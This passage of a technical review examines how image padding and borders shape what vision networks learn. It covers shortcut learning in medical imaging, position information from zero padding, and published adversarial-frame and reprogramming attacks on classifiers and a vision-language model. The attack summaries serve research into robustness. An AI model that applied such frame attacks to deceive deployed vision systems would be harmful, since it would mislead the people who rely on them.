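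Performance at another hospital also can't establish whether a network relies on shortcuts. On X-rays from a different dataset, networks trained on images without the lungs had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63, as expected if they had learned shortcuts specific to PadChest. But networks trained on only the lungs or the rectangle around them had similar AUCs, between 0.51 and 0.67.

The same masks gave a different result for glaucoma, which doctors diagnose partly from the optic disc at the back of the eye. Networks trained and tested without the disc had an AUC of 0.58, or 0.44 when the surrounding rectangle was also removed. With only the disc visible, the AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.68 for the complete image. But when the researchers enlarged the visible area around the disc in only one class, the network's AUC changed. Its output therefore depended partly on the size of that area, even though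 disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma.

A more targeted approach is to mask only the regions that seem to contain a shortcut. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) reports that this often preserved or improved accuracy, while masking regions relevant to the task usually reduced it. On tissue slides, and for one network on skin lesions, masking the shortcut regions widened the accuracy gap between groups of images, which may mean the shortcut and the real evidence overlap in the image.

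Padding can also affect segmentation, in which a network labels each pixel rather than the whole image. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. In the first, ultrasound images contained text and measurement marks that doctors had added. Removing these lowered the network's Dice score for outlining a fetal head from 77% to 71%. The Dice score compares the overlap between two regions with their combined size.

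The editing might explain part of that drop, but Lin and colleagues also had recordings of doctors adding the marks to a frozen image. The network's outline changed as the marks appeared, even though the anatomy stayed the same. For the fetal head, the outlines before and after the marks were added had a Dice score of 89%, compared with 98% for a network trained on images without marks.

The second example involves skin lesions and the zeros that convolutional networks add at each layer. Most training images had the lesion near the centre, so the pixels near the border, which these zeros affect, almost always showed healthy skin. The network learned to label the border as background and missed lesions there. Lin and colleagues then trained a network on randomly chosen quarters of the images, in which lesions often touched the border, and its accuracy no longer fell with distance from the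 centre.

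## How padding inside convolutional networks affects features and attacks

The zeros that led the skin-lesion network to miss lesions near the border are added at every convolution, and they alter the network's features along the edge even when the image is blank.

### The edge effect on a blank image

If every pixel in an image has the value 1, a 3×3 averaging filter outputs 9/9 = 1 in the interior. At an edge pixel outside the corners, three of the nine values under the filter are padding zeros, so the output is 6/9. At a corner, five are zeros, so the output is 4/9. The output image has a dim frame with darker corners, although the input was uniform.

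The next layer puts a new ring of zeros around this output and averages again:

| Position | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Outermost pixel, middle of a side | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| One pixel further in | 1 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Two pixels further in | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Three pixels further in | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each layer carries the effect of padding one pixel further inwards, or two pixels of the original image once the network has halved the resolution. ResNet-20, a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, has seven layers at full resolution and six more after the first halving, which is enough for the effect to reach the centre of a 32×32 image from every side.

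Zero padding makes the values in a convolutional network depend on the distance to the edge, so later filters can respond to position. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), which deals with image generators, uses the fact that a location with many zeros around it must lie near the boundary.

Copying, mirroring or wrapping would fill the ring with ones, so the output would be 1 everywhere. On a real photograph, these fills leave their own traces, such as the sudden jump that wrapping often creates.

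Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, similarly tested a trained traffic-light detector with an input of zeros. The image matched its padding, so the first layer's average output was uniform. But trained layers also add constants to their results, so the second layer received non-zero values surrounded by zero padding. Its output had a border one pixel wide, lower than the interior on the left and higher on the other three sides. The border grew thicker in deeper layers, and from the eighth layer it spread inwards.

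Padding also makes coverage of edge and interior pixels less uneven. Without it, a 3×3 filter covers a corner pixel in only one position, compared with nine for an interior pixel. With a ring of zeros, the filter covers the corner in four positions. The remaining difference compounds over the layers, so information at the edge has fewer routes to the output.

### Reading position from the features

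*Position, Padding and Predictions* froze trained networks and added a small module that had to produce the same target image from the features of every photograph, such as a ramp from dark on the left to bright on the right. The target is unrelated to the photograph, so the module can succeed only if the features carry information about position. The correlation between its output and the ramp was 0.93 with features from ResNet-152 and 0.74 with features from VGG16, but 0.01 when the module received the raw image. With ResNet-152, the correlation reached 0.99 on black images.

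Deeper layers carried more of this information. In VGG16, the correlation rose from 0.10 for the first block of layers to 0.66 for the last. Removing the padding cut VGG16's overall score from 0.74 to 0.38, but the network had been trained with padding, so removing it probably disturbed other features too.

The researchers also trained a five-layer network separately with each fill. The correlation was 0.41 with zeros, 0.30 with wrapping, 0.22 with copied edges, 0.21 with mirroring and 0.20 with no padding.

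*Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found this measure too noisy to rank the types of padding. Across five trained copies of ResNet50, it averaged 0.33 for zeros and 0.35 for copied edges, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 for both.

Their alternative uses crops from large satellite images. They compute a network's features twice, once with ordinary padding and once with the crop's real surroundings, and divide the average difference by the normal variation in the features. In ResNet50, training raised this ratio from below 0.1 to between 0.66 and 0.82 for every fill, including random values designed to contain no consistent pattern. In the trained networks, the difference was usually largest in the corners.

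Changing what fills the padding therefore removes the edge effect from the blank-image calculation, but not from a trained network. Lin and colleagues conclude that the pattern develops because it helps networks learn. Its growth during training is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Their measure averages the size of the differences, so it also includes errors at the edge that vary from image to image and may carry little information about position.

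Another possibility is that training partly compensates for padding errors. In *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025), an image-sharpening network reduced its error near the edge to about the same level whatever values filled the padding, even though zeros were by far the worst estimate of the missing pixels.

The fact that a module can read position from the features doesn't show that the classifier uses it. *Position, Padding and Predictions* tested this more directly by having a ResNet-18 classify a CIFAR-10 picture placed in a random cell of a larger blank canvas. With a white canvas of 13×13 cells, accuracy was 79.7% with zero padding and 24.9% without. With a black canvas, it was 81.7% with padding and 78.8% without. The canvas was not normalised, so black pixels had a value of zero and could serve much the same function as zero padding.

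In this experiment, a picture's position was unrelated to its class, so padding can have a large effect on accuracy without giving the network any clue to the class.

Whether position information helps also depends on the task. For labelling the pixels of street scenes, zero padding and mirror padding gave almost the same overall score, 74.0% and 73.9%, but zero padding did slightly better near the border. For recognising ground textures, which have no natural top or bottom, a ResNet-50 reached 85.0% with mirror padding and 81.7% with zero padding. Removing the padding gave worse results than either in both tasks.

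### Uneven padding and blind spots

A convolutional network can use the zero padding on one side of an image but not the other. This can happen when the network shrinks its feature maps by moving a filter two pixels at a time, as networks often do. Suppose a 3×3 filter moves this way across 224 columns with a column of zeros added at each end, for a total of 226. It covers columns 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, and finally 223 to 225, so it uses the zeros in column 1 but never reaches those in column 226.

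ResNet and MobileNet networks shrink their features in this way five times. The zeros affect opposite sides equally only if the input's height and width are one more than a multiple of 32, such as 225. At the usual size of 224, the zeros affect only the top and left at every shrinking step. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the learned filters in some layers were lopsided on average.

Retraining five ImageNet classifiers at 225×225, with one row and one column of constant filler that added no information to the images, made their filters much more symmetrical and raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. ResNet-50, for example, went from 75.65% to 76.01%. Part of the gain may come from the final grid of features, which the larger input increases from 7×7 to 8×8.

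Edge effects can do more damage when the object is small. The traffic-light detector found a light in one frame of a driving sequence but missed it in the next, after a slight vertical shift, giving it a score of only 7%. Shifting the frame up or down restored a high score.

The researchers then placed a single traffic light at many locations and recorded the score for each. The detector failed in a horizontal band near the top, where a blank input had also produced higher scores for "background" and lower scores for "traffic light".

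Replacing the zeros with mirrored padding made the scores nearly uniform before any retraining. This suggests that the zeros caused the uneven scores, rather than a shortage of training examples at that height. Retraining with mirrored padding raised average precision from 49.6% to 57.0%. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between its box and the true box was at least half of their combined area.

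Alsallakh and colleagues expect ImageNet classifiers to suffer less, since most of the objects are away from the edge.

### Newer networks

Modern convolutional networks with very large filters also get information about absolute position from padding, according to *Scaling Up Your Kernels* (2024). *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) shows how padding can mislead researchers studying a recent model. A group of units seemed to respond strongly to every stimulus, but the group disappeared when the researchers sampled only the central regions of the feature maps. They kept the edge units in their main analysis because padding effects are part of how the network normally works.

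A vision transformer usually divides the image exactly into patches, so it needs no zero padding around the edges. Older designs add a learned vector to each patch to mark its position. Many newer designs use rotary encoding, which makes the interaction between two patches depend on the offset between them rather than on their absolute positions.

The edge of an image provides information about position even without padding. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, trained simple classifiers to read a patch's row and column from the early layers of four rotary transformers. They shuffled the patches' contents so that the scene couldn't reveal position. The classifiers were right 95% to 100% of the time for patches at the border but only 14% to 56% at the centre, where guessing would give 7%. A border patch has no neighbours beyond the edge, which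 distinguishes it from the others.

Rotary transformers also have a few extra tokens that don't belong to any patch and could serve as fixed reference points. When Mannes and colleagues stopped the patches from using them, accuracy at the border was still 72% to 91%.

Position information doesn't always last until the final layer. Mannes and colleagues could read a patch's exact position perfectly at the start of one ordinary ImageNet transformer with learned position vectors, but only 8% of the time at the last block. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tested the output features of 11 transformers on microscope images with no preferred direction. On a scale where 1 means perfect prediction of a patch's coordinates, DINOv3, which learns without labels, scored 0.97, while an ImageNet classifier scored 0.07 and the image-text model CLIP scored 0.12. *INSID3* (2026)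 also reports that DINOv3 tends to match patches at the same location in different images.

A method that selects patches can therefore favour the edges for reasons unrelated to content. In *Mutual Enhancement Between Global Tokens and Patch Tokens* (2026), nearly half of one set of selected patches lay along the left and right edges, and the preference remained on images with no visual features. According to the paper, this happens because these patches carry extra information about position. This is another reason to be cautious about Carter and colleagues' map of ImageNet border pixels, although they used a different search and different networks.

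Position can still be a real clue to the class in some datasets. Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, removed the position vectors from transformers before training them. Accuracy improved on satellite images, where the camera's position is arbitrary, but fell sharply on photographs of house numbers, where the task is to name the middle digit.

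### Where ordinary attacks change the image

Gavrikov and Keuper studied how padding affects adversarial perturbations that may fall anywhere in the image. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, padding every convolution with zeros, wrapped values, copied edges or mirrored values, and using filters 3, 5, 7 or 9 pixels wide. For most results, they averaged ten training runs and attacked 1,000 test images. CIFAR-10 images are already square, so input padding did not affect the results.

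The attacks had two kinds of limit. An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each colour value separately, so changing one pixel doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the others. An ℓ2 limit caps the square root of the summed squared changes across the whole image, so a change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere, and the attacker does better by concentrating changes where they do the most damage.

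Three attacks searched for perturbations within these limits. APGD repeatedly follows the gradient to increase the model's error. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Square tries random changes in square patches, without using gradients.

With 3×3 filters and normal training, all four fills gave between 90.1% and 90.3% accuracy on unaltered images. Robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, varied more. The table shows the results for AutoAttack, a standard sequence of attacks.

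| Training and filter size | Zeros | Wrapped | Copied edge | Mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 3×3 | 8.5% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Normal, 9×9 | 39.2% | 30.5% | 36.4% | 34.8% |
| Adversarial, 3×3 | 36.9% | 32.1% | 35.9% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial, 9×9 | 37.5% | 31.1% | 36.9% | 37.3% |

The normally trained networks seem to have faced weaker attacks, because the stronger ones pushed their accuracy below chance, so the upper and lower halves of the table are not comparable. Larger filters helped normally trained networks a great deal, but they also come with wider padding. Gavrikov and Keuper think the filters are more likely than the padding to have caused the improvement.

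After adversarial training, the advantage of zero padding over copying and mirroring shrank to one percentage point or less. Even this small advantage may depend on the test, because AutoAttack starts with APGD and runs its other attacks only on images the model still classifies correctly. Zero padding did best against APGD with an ℓ∞ limit, but never had the best average across the separate attacks. With 3×3 filters, mirroring was also more accurate on unaltered images, at 73.1% compared with 71.8% for zero padding.

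Gavrikov and Keuper then mapped the average size of the perturbations in successful attacks on the 3×3 networks. In the normally trained networks, ℓ2 perturbations were concentrated in the centre, where CIFAR-10 objects usually are. With copied or mirrored padding, APGD's ℓ2 perturbations also increased at the boundary.

The ℓ∞ perturbations covered the image more evenly, except at the outermost pixels and their close neighbours. APGD and, to a lesser extent, FAB changed these pixels more than the rest, while Square changed them much less. All the attacks targeted the same networks, and the class information in the border pixels was the same for each, so it can't explain the opposite patterns. They must come from how each attack searches or from which images it managed to fool.

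The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. Under an ℓ∞ limit, APGD uses only the sign of each value's gradient, so it can change a pixel by the full permitted amount even if that pixel has little influence on the answer.

In the attribution maps of normally trained networks with zero padding, successful ℓ∞ APGD attacks moved the attribution towards the centre of the image, even though the perturbations were larger at the edge. In networks trained on the same images with other padding fills, strong attacks moved it towards the boundary.

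Adversarial training removed most of the edge pattern from the ℓ∞ perturbations, though the results varied more between runs. With an ℓ2 limit, edge anomalies remained for copied and mirrored padding and also appeared for wrapping. The loss of the ℓ∞ pattern doesn't rule out a cue in the dataset's border pixels. The dataset hadn't changed, so any such cue would still have been available, but adversarial training may have taught the network to stop using it.

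Gavrikov and Keuper attribute the edge anomalies to padding because the anomalies occur where the filters overlap it. Removing the padding lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 90.3% to 87.2% and robust accuracy against weak ℓ∞ APGD attacks from 15.2% to 9.8%. The unpadded network also ended with a 4×4 grid of features instead of 8×8, which may account for some of the loss.

These experiments cover one small network and one dataset of mostly centred objects. Transformers have a different pattern that also comes from the architecture. According to *One Pixel is All I Need* (2024), their sensitivity to small changes follows the patch grid whatever the image shows, and is higher at patch centres than at patch edges.

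A cluster of changed pixels at the edge can therefore result from the network's padding and the attack's search method, even if the network has learned no link between the border and a class. The location is even weaker evidence of such a link when an attack may alter only a frame around the image, because the attacker chose that location in advance.

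## Attacks confined to a frame around the image

An adversarial frame is an adversarial perturbation confined to a thin band around the image. The attacker can give the pixels in the band any colour, but the picture inside the band stays the same. Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, looked for a single frame that would make a classifier fail on almost any photograph. Let $x_i \oplus \theta$ be photograph $x_i$ surrounded by the frame $\theta$, and let $y_i$ be its correct class. Over $N$ photographs, their objective is

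$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log f_{y_i}(x_i \oplus \theta)$$

The researchers optimised one frame on training images to make the probability of the correct class as low as possible on average, then measured accuracy on validation images. Because all the photographs share this frame, the attacker can't adapt it to a particular picture.

### Optimised, random and black frames

Żołna and colleagues attacked PyTorch's pretrained ResNet-50, which classifies 76.1% of ImageNet validation images correctly without a frame. A one-pixel frame around a 224×224 photograph has 900 pixels, less than 2% of the enlarged image. The table shows the network's accuracy with an optimised frame and with two unoptimised frames.

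| Frame width | Optimised | Random colours | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 10.5% | 70.1% | 73.0% |
| 2 pixels | 0.4% | 67.6% | 72.9% |
| 3 pixels | 0.1% | 68.4% | 72.4% |
| 4 pixels | 0.1% | 67.3% | 72.3% |

With 1,000 classes, guessing would give 0.1%.

The random and black frames are controls. Adding any frame enlarges the input and, in this network, the final grid of features. It also separates the photograph from the convolutional padding and usually creates a long straight edge. A black frame does all this without optimised content, and at a width of one pixel it lowers accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The optimised frame lowers it by 66 points, so about 62 of those points depend on the colours the attacker chose.

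The drop in accuracy hardly grows as the black frame gets wider, which suggests that it comes mainly from the presence of a frame rather than its area. The experiment can't separate the effects of the larger input and the new edge. It shows that this network, whose standard preprocessing crops photographs without padding them, is slightly sensitive to a plain band like those that letterboxing adds. More than 3% of the answers may have changed, because a black frame can also turn some wrong answers into right ones.

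The random frame, a band of clashing colours, lowers accuracy by 6 to 9 points, far less than an optimised frame does.

The same approach worked on a video classifier with 101 classes of human action, though it needed wider frames. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 65.8% with a one-pixel frame and to 2.1% with a four-pixel frame, while black frames left it at about 85%. The videos were 112×112 pixels, so each frame covered a larger share of the picture than on ImageNet.

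### Maypoles and heatmaps

The ResNet-50 usually classified framed photographs as a maypole, a tall pole with coloured ribbons, whether they showed a terrier, an elephant or a petrol pump. This happened even when Żołna and colleagues optimised the frame again from the start. They suggest that a maypole is so colourful that a thin frame can easily resemble one.

The objective doesn't specify maypoles as a target, but raising the score of a single other class lowers the probability of the correct class in every photograph because of the softmax.

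To check whether the attack needs a class as convenient as maypole, the researchers picked eight target classes at random and optimised a four-pixel frame for each. The classifier assigned the target class to between 99.2% and almost 100% of the framed images, with an average of 99.7%. The attack therefore doesn't depend on maypole, but the result doesn't test their explanation of why maypole is the usual answer.

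They also made heatmaps with Grad-CAM, an attribution method that highlights the regions contributing to a class's score. In the published examples, the heatmaps highlighted the object in the original photograph and the borders in the framed one. Grad-CAM usually works from the network's last grid of features, whose cells are spaced about 30 pixels apart in the image, so it can't separate a three-pixel frame from the strip of photograph beside it.

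Attacks confined to the frame don't always shift the region highlighted by Grad-CAM to the border. Alrasheedi and Zhong (2023), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary*, made Grad-CAM maps for three photographs with five-pixel frames. All three frames changed the classifier's prediction, but one map highlighted a region away from the frame.

### The order of resizing and framing

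Some classifiers accept only one input size, so Żołna and colleagues compared four ways of fitting the frame. The table shows the ResNet-50's accuracy with each.

| Procedure | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the frame outside the photograph, without resizing | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Shrink the photograph, then add the frame | 33.9% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
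| Cover the photograph's outermost pixels with the frame | 43.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Add the frame, then shrink the whole image | 56.1% | 20.0% | 5.3% | 1.2% |

The last procedure is the least effective because resizing mixes the frame's colours with those of neighbouring pixels. This mixing affects all of a one-pixel frame but leaves most of a four-pixel frame intact.

The most damaging procedure keeps every original pixel, so the attack doesn't depend on removing information from the photograph's border. Covering the border pixels does less damage than shrinking the photograph to make room for the frame, perhaps partly because the researchers reused the frame they had optimised for shrunken photographs.

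The difference between the first two procedures is harder to explain. Their one-pixel-wide frames have 900 and 892 pixels, yet accuracy differs by 23 points. One possible reason is the difference in input size, which changes how the network's filters line up with the frame and the size of the final feature grid.

A claim that a one-pixel frame defeats a classifier means little without details of the preprocessing, which can change accuracy on the same network from 10.5% to 56.1%. The published black and random controls apply only to the first procedure.

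### A separate frame for each photograph

In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) computed a separate frame for each photograph and placed it over the outermost pixels. The frames were two pixels wide (3.5% of a 224×224 image) when any wrong class counted as success, and three pixels wide (5.3%) when the attack had to produce a particular class. When the attack could use the network's gradients, it succeeded every time on both a VGG16 and a ResNet-50.

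The researchers also tested a search that used only the network's output scores. It tried random changes to the frame and kept those that helped the attack. Within 10,000 trials, it found a two-pixel-wide frame that caused a mistake for 90% of images on VGG16 and 94% on ResNet-50, and the median number of trials was below 800 for both. Harmful frames are therefore common enough to find by trial and error. Making the network predict a chosen class was harder, and the search succeeded for 66% of images on VGG16 and 88% on ResNet-50 within 50,000 trials.

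These frames are specific to a network. Croce and colleagues also optimised frames to make a network assign a chosen class to any photograph. On new images, the frames succeeded more than 99% of the time on the network used to make them, but 0.0% of the time on the other network. They could still have caused other mistakes there, since only the chosen class counted as a success. The result resembles what Carter and colleagues found, that pixels sufficient for one network to classify an image are usually not sufficient for another.

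Żołna and colleagues suggest that frames do more damage per pixel than adversarial patches, small optimised stickers placed on the picture. In earlier research, a patch covering about 2% of the image changed the classifier's answer for 79% of images. But the attacker's task is easier with a frame, because its position is fixed, whereas those patches had to work in different places.

### Faint changes to the border and background

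Frames with unrestricted colours are easy to see. Alrasheedi and Zhong instead made faint changes to the photograph's own border pixels, widening the band until the classifier's answer changed. They tested six convolutional networks and two versions of a vision transformer, using subsets of ImageNet with 10 or 200 classes. The average success rate was 56% with a five-pixel band, 82% with a ten-pixel band and 95% with a 20-pixel band, but the 20-pixel band covered about a third of the image and could include part of the object.

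*Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (Rothberg, Chen and colleagues, 2019) went further and allowed faint changes anywhere outside a box around the object. On nine photographs, Inception v3's average confidence in the correct class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002, and the correct class was never among its top ten. The model classified a hen as a potter's wheel and a great white shark as a parachute.

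This demonstration used only nine photographs, and the network had already misclassified one of them, a kite, as an umbrella. The attack changed 49% of the pixels on average, from 16% for a hammer to 76% for the kite. A detection network had drawn the boxes, and some of them left out parts of the object, so not all the changes were in the background. *Attack Anything* (2024), which attacked object detectors, later used masks instead of boxes to separate objects from their backgrounds.

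Rothberg and colleagues also trained small networks on images with adversarial changes around an unaltered centre. On CIFAR-10, this training cut the average error score under the same kind of attack from 2.96 to 0.23, and the score on ordinary images improved slightly, from 0.214 to 0.211. Much of the original sensitivity to the area around the centre was therefore unnecessary for classifying ordinary images. The comparison involved one network of each kind, so the small improvement on ordinary images could be due to chance.

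### Surrounds that give a network a new task

In the attacks described so far, the frame makes the network fail at its usual task. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, instead used the frame to make ImageNet classifiers do a different task. They put a 36×36 picture containing one to ten white squares in the middle of a 299×299 input and optimised everything around it so that the classifier counted the squares. They assigned the first ten ImageNet classes to the counts one to ten, so "ostrich" meant ten squares.

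The weights of the six networks tested never changed. All six counted the squares correctly at least 97.6% of the time. With other frames, they classified handwritten digits from MNIST with 95% to 98% accuracy and CIFAR-10 pictures with 59% to 69%.

This requires more than pushing every image towards the same class. In a purely linear classifier, the score for class $c$ would be

$$z_c = w_c \cdot x + u_c \cdot \theta$$

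where $x$ is the picture in the centre, $\theta$ is the surround, and $w_c$ and $u_c$ are the weights for each. The second term is the same for every picture. The surround could therefore raise the score for "maypole" on every input, but it couldn't change how the classifier weighs the pixels in the centre. For a surround to set a new task, the network has to combine the two regions in a nonlinear way.

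Shuffling the pixels of the digits barely affected accuracy, so the method doesn't depend on the digits looking like anything in a photograph. Training on ImageNet mattered. With random weights, five of the six networks reached only 10% to 45% accuracy on the digits, although the sixth reached 93%.

These surrounds are much larger than ordinary borders. In the digit task, the picture is 28×28 pixels and the surround takes up 99% of the input. The experiment shows how much a surround can do when it is nearly the whole image, but it provides little evidence about a band one or two pixels wide.

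Researchers now use the same idea to adapt models to new tasks, under the name visual prompting or visual reprogramming. The definition in *Attribute-based Visual Reprogramming for Vision-Language Models* (2025) is

$$f_{\text{in}}(x) = \text{Pad}(x) + \delta \odot M$$

$\text{Pad}(x)$ is the image with zeros around it, $\delta$ contains the trainable values, and $M$ is 1 in the padding and 0 on the image. Training therefore changes only the padding.

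*You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on how much the trained padding contributes. The researchers put 192×192 images inside a 16-pixel border, which makes up 27% of the input. They left the border untrained and improved the rule that converts a network's 1,000 ImageNet scores into the new classes. With the new rule, a ResNet-18 averaged 68.6% accuracy across 12 datasets. The best comparable earlier rule averaged 46.7%, even after 200 rounds of training the border. The earlier experiments arranged the image and padding differently, but the new rule was still much better with that arrangement.

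Training the border for 20 rounds raised the new average only to 69.3%. The main exception was photographs of house numbers, where accuracy rose from 72% to 77% on ResNet-18 and from 57% to 69% on a larger network. Much of the accuracy researchers had credited to the trained border may therefore have been achievable without it. This objection doesn't apply to the square-counting experiment, where classes were matched to counts arbitrarily, so the accuracy had to come from the surround.

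### Transformers and vision-language models

Most of these attacks targeted convolutional networks, where the effect of a border spreads inwards layer by layer. In a vision transformer, every patch can influence every other from the first layer. A two-pixel frame over the edge of a 224×224 image covers 3.5% of the pixels, but it changes 52 of the 196 patches in a model with 16-pixel patches, and 24 of the 49 in a model with 32-pixel patches.

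Alrasheedi and Zhong found transformers at least as vulnerable as most convolutional networks. Visible five-pixel frames, optimised separately for each image, succeeded on 99% of images for a transformer trained on the ten-class dataset and on 85% to 99.7% for the six convolutional networks. The comparison isn't exact, because they retrained more of the transformer and used slightly different settings to attack it. They report no results for black or random frames.

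Such controls are especially important for transformers because a frame can move the photograph relative to the patch grid. *PPOM* (2026) reports that shifting an image by a few pixels substantially increases disagreement between the predictions of CLIP-based classifiers. Some of the changes in prediction after adding a frame could therefore come from the shift.

Plain padding seems to have little effect on CLIP's overall features for unaltered images. Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *TTP*, compared the features before and after padding and found that they stayed similar for unaltered images but changed much more for images with adversarial changes. This is compatible with the results on shifted images, since a small change in the features can be enough to switch the prediction between two close classes.

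The researchers used this difference to detect attacks, then optimised the padding to make CLIP's predictions more confident. Across eight datasets, accuracy on attacked images rose from 0% to 39.7%, with almost no loss on ordinary images. Padding accounted for only part of the improvement, since averaging predictions over several altered copies of each image already gave 34.3%, though this lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 7 points.

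Vulnerability also varies widely between transformers. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), the success rate of adversarial patches ranged from 40% to 99.97% across four models that classify whether an image contains a person. The paper attributes much of this variation to how the models were pretrained. The attacks used patches, not frames, but the range is a reason not to generalise from one transformer to all of them.

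*Semantic Router* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one frame could make a vision-language model give different wrong answers depending on what the image showed. On Qwen2.5-VL, a single frame produced the intended wrong answer 93% of the time with two kinds of image and two target answers, and 66% with five. The researchers had full access to the model when they optimised the frame.

To explain this, they approximate the model's features for an image $x$ with a perturbation $\delta$ as

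$$\phi(x + \delta) \approx \phi(\delta) + J_\delta\, x$$

The first term is the same for every image. The matrix $J_\delta$ describes how the features respond to the image's content, and in a nonlinear model it depends on the perturbation. In an experiment on LLaVA-1.5 with five ImageNet classes, the perturbation moved every image's features far from their original values, towards the features of the perturbation on a blank image. The five classes still formed separate groups, so the features kept information about what each photograph showed even though the perturbation dominated them.

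## What a successful padding perturbation shows and does not show

An optimised frame can make a classifier label a terrier as a maypole while every pixel of the dog stays the same. A natural conclusion is that the classifier normally uses the wrong part of the picture. The argument for it has four steps:

1. The padding contains nothing about the object.
2. Changing only the padding changes the predicted class.
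3. The output therefore depends on the padding.
4. The model therefore uses irrelevant context when it classifies ordinary images.

A padding band that is the same in every image contains no information about the object, but copied edges and bands of varying width do. If changing only the padding changes the prediction, the classifier's output depends on the padding. Concluding that the classifier also relies on ordinary padding goes further than this result, because images with ordinary padding were not tested in the attack.

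There are good reasons to take the argument seriously. A person gives the same answer whatever surrounds the photograph, so a classifier that doesn't is responding to more than the object. Training also rewards any signal that predicts the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) points out that "a tail" is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. The aeroplane network that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied did use its padding. A network that relies on the colours in its padding should respond when they change, so we would expect an attack on the padding to succeed.

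A successful attack is only weak evidence that a network relies on the padding if attacks succeed almost as often on networks that don't. Suppose 20% of networks rely on the padding, and attacks succeed on all of those and on 95% of the others. A successful attack then raises the probability that a network relies on the padding from 20% to only about 21%.

Żołna and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 trained with a standard recipe that crops photographs and adds no frame. Its training data contained no framed images apart from the occasional photograph with a printed border, yet a two-pixel frame made it fail almost every time.

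A theorem also suggests that sensitivity is common. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove that for any classifier of $n \times n$ images, small changes can alter the predicted class of nearly every image in all classes but one. When changes are measured by the number of pixels altered, "small" means on the order of $n$ of the $n^2$ pixels, the same order as the $4n-4$ pixels in a one-pixel border. But the theorem doesn't show that the changes can all be confined to the border, and it covers all possible images, most of which look like noise.

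### A linear model with blank padding

A linear model can be sensitive to padding that it has never used. Let the label $y$ be 0 or 1, and let the model compute a score $z = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, called the logit, and a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With the usual training loss, the gradient for each weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j} = (p - y)\,x_j$$

If input $j$ is a padding value that is zero in every image, this gradient is always zero, so $w_j$ keeps its random initial value unless training uses weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at each step. The weight has no effect on ordinary images because the model multiplies it by zero.

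Now suppose there are 6,000 such inputs, or 2,000 colour pixels, and that the initial weights have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. An attacker may change each input by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. The best attack raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, or the reverse, so that every change pushes the logit the same way:

$$\Delta z = \frac{8}{255}\sum_j |w_j| \approx 0.031 \times 6000 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 1.5$$

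The factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.8, is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. An attack of this strength can lower the logit from 1 to −0.5 and the probability from 73% to 38%, which changes the predicted class even though the padding never carried any information and the model never used it.

Random changes of the same size would typically move the logit by only about 0.02, because their effects mostly cancel out. A large gap between optimised and random padding is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything about padding. The same optimised padding would also have almost no effect on a second copy of the model trained from different random weights.

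The effect also depends on preprocessing. If zero is the darkest value allowed, the attacker can only brighten the padding, which halves the effect to about 0.75. If the padding has another constant value $c$, such as the −2 that black becomes after normalisation, the gradient is $(p-y)c$ for every padding weight. The weights then all shift by the same amount and act together as an extra bias term, but the random differences between them remain. If the padding and its weights both start at zero, the weights stay at zero and the attack has no effect.

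He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, derive the same result for linear regression. They also study adding noise to the unused inputs during training so that the model learns to ignore them. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and $N$ training examples, the weight on an unused input is on the order of $1/(\sigma\sqrt{N})$, so noise a tenth as strong needs a hundred times as many examples to shrink the weight as much.

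### Theory for data that leave directions unused

Zero-padded images are a simple case of data that occupy only part of the input space. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, each of which outputs zero when its input is negative. The data have $d$ dimensions but never vary in $\ell$ of them. The proof first rotates the data so that the last $\ell$ inputs are always zero, as they are in blank padding.

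As in the linear model, the weights on those inputs keep their initial values. With high probability, the gradient of the output in the unused directions has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

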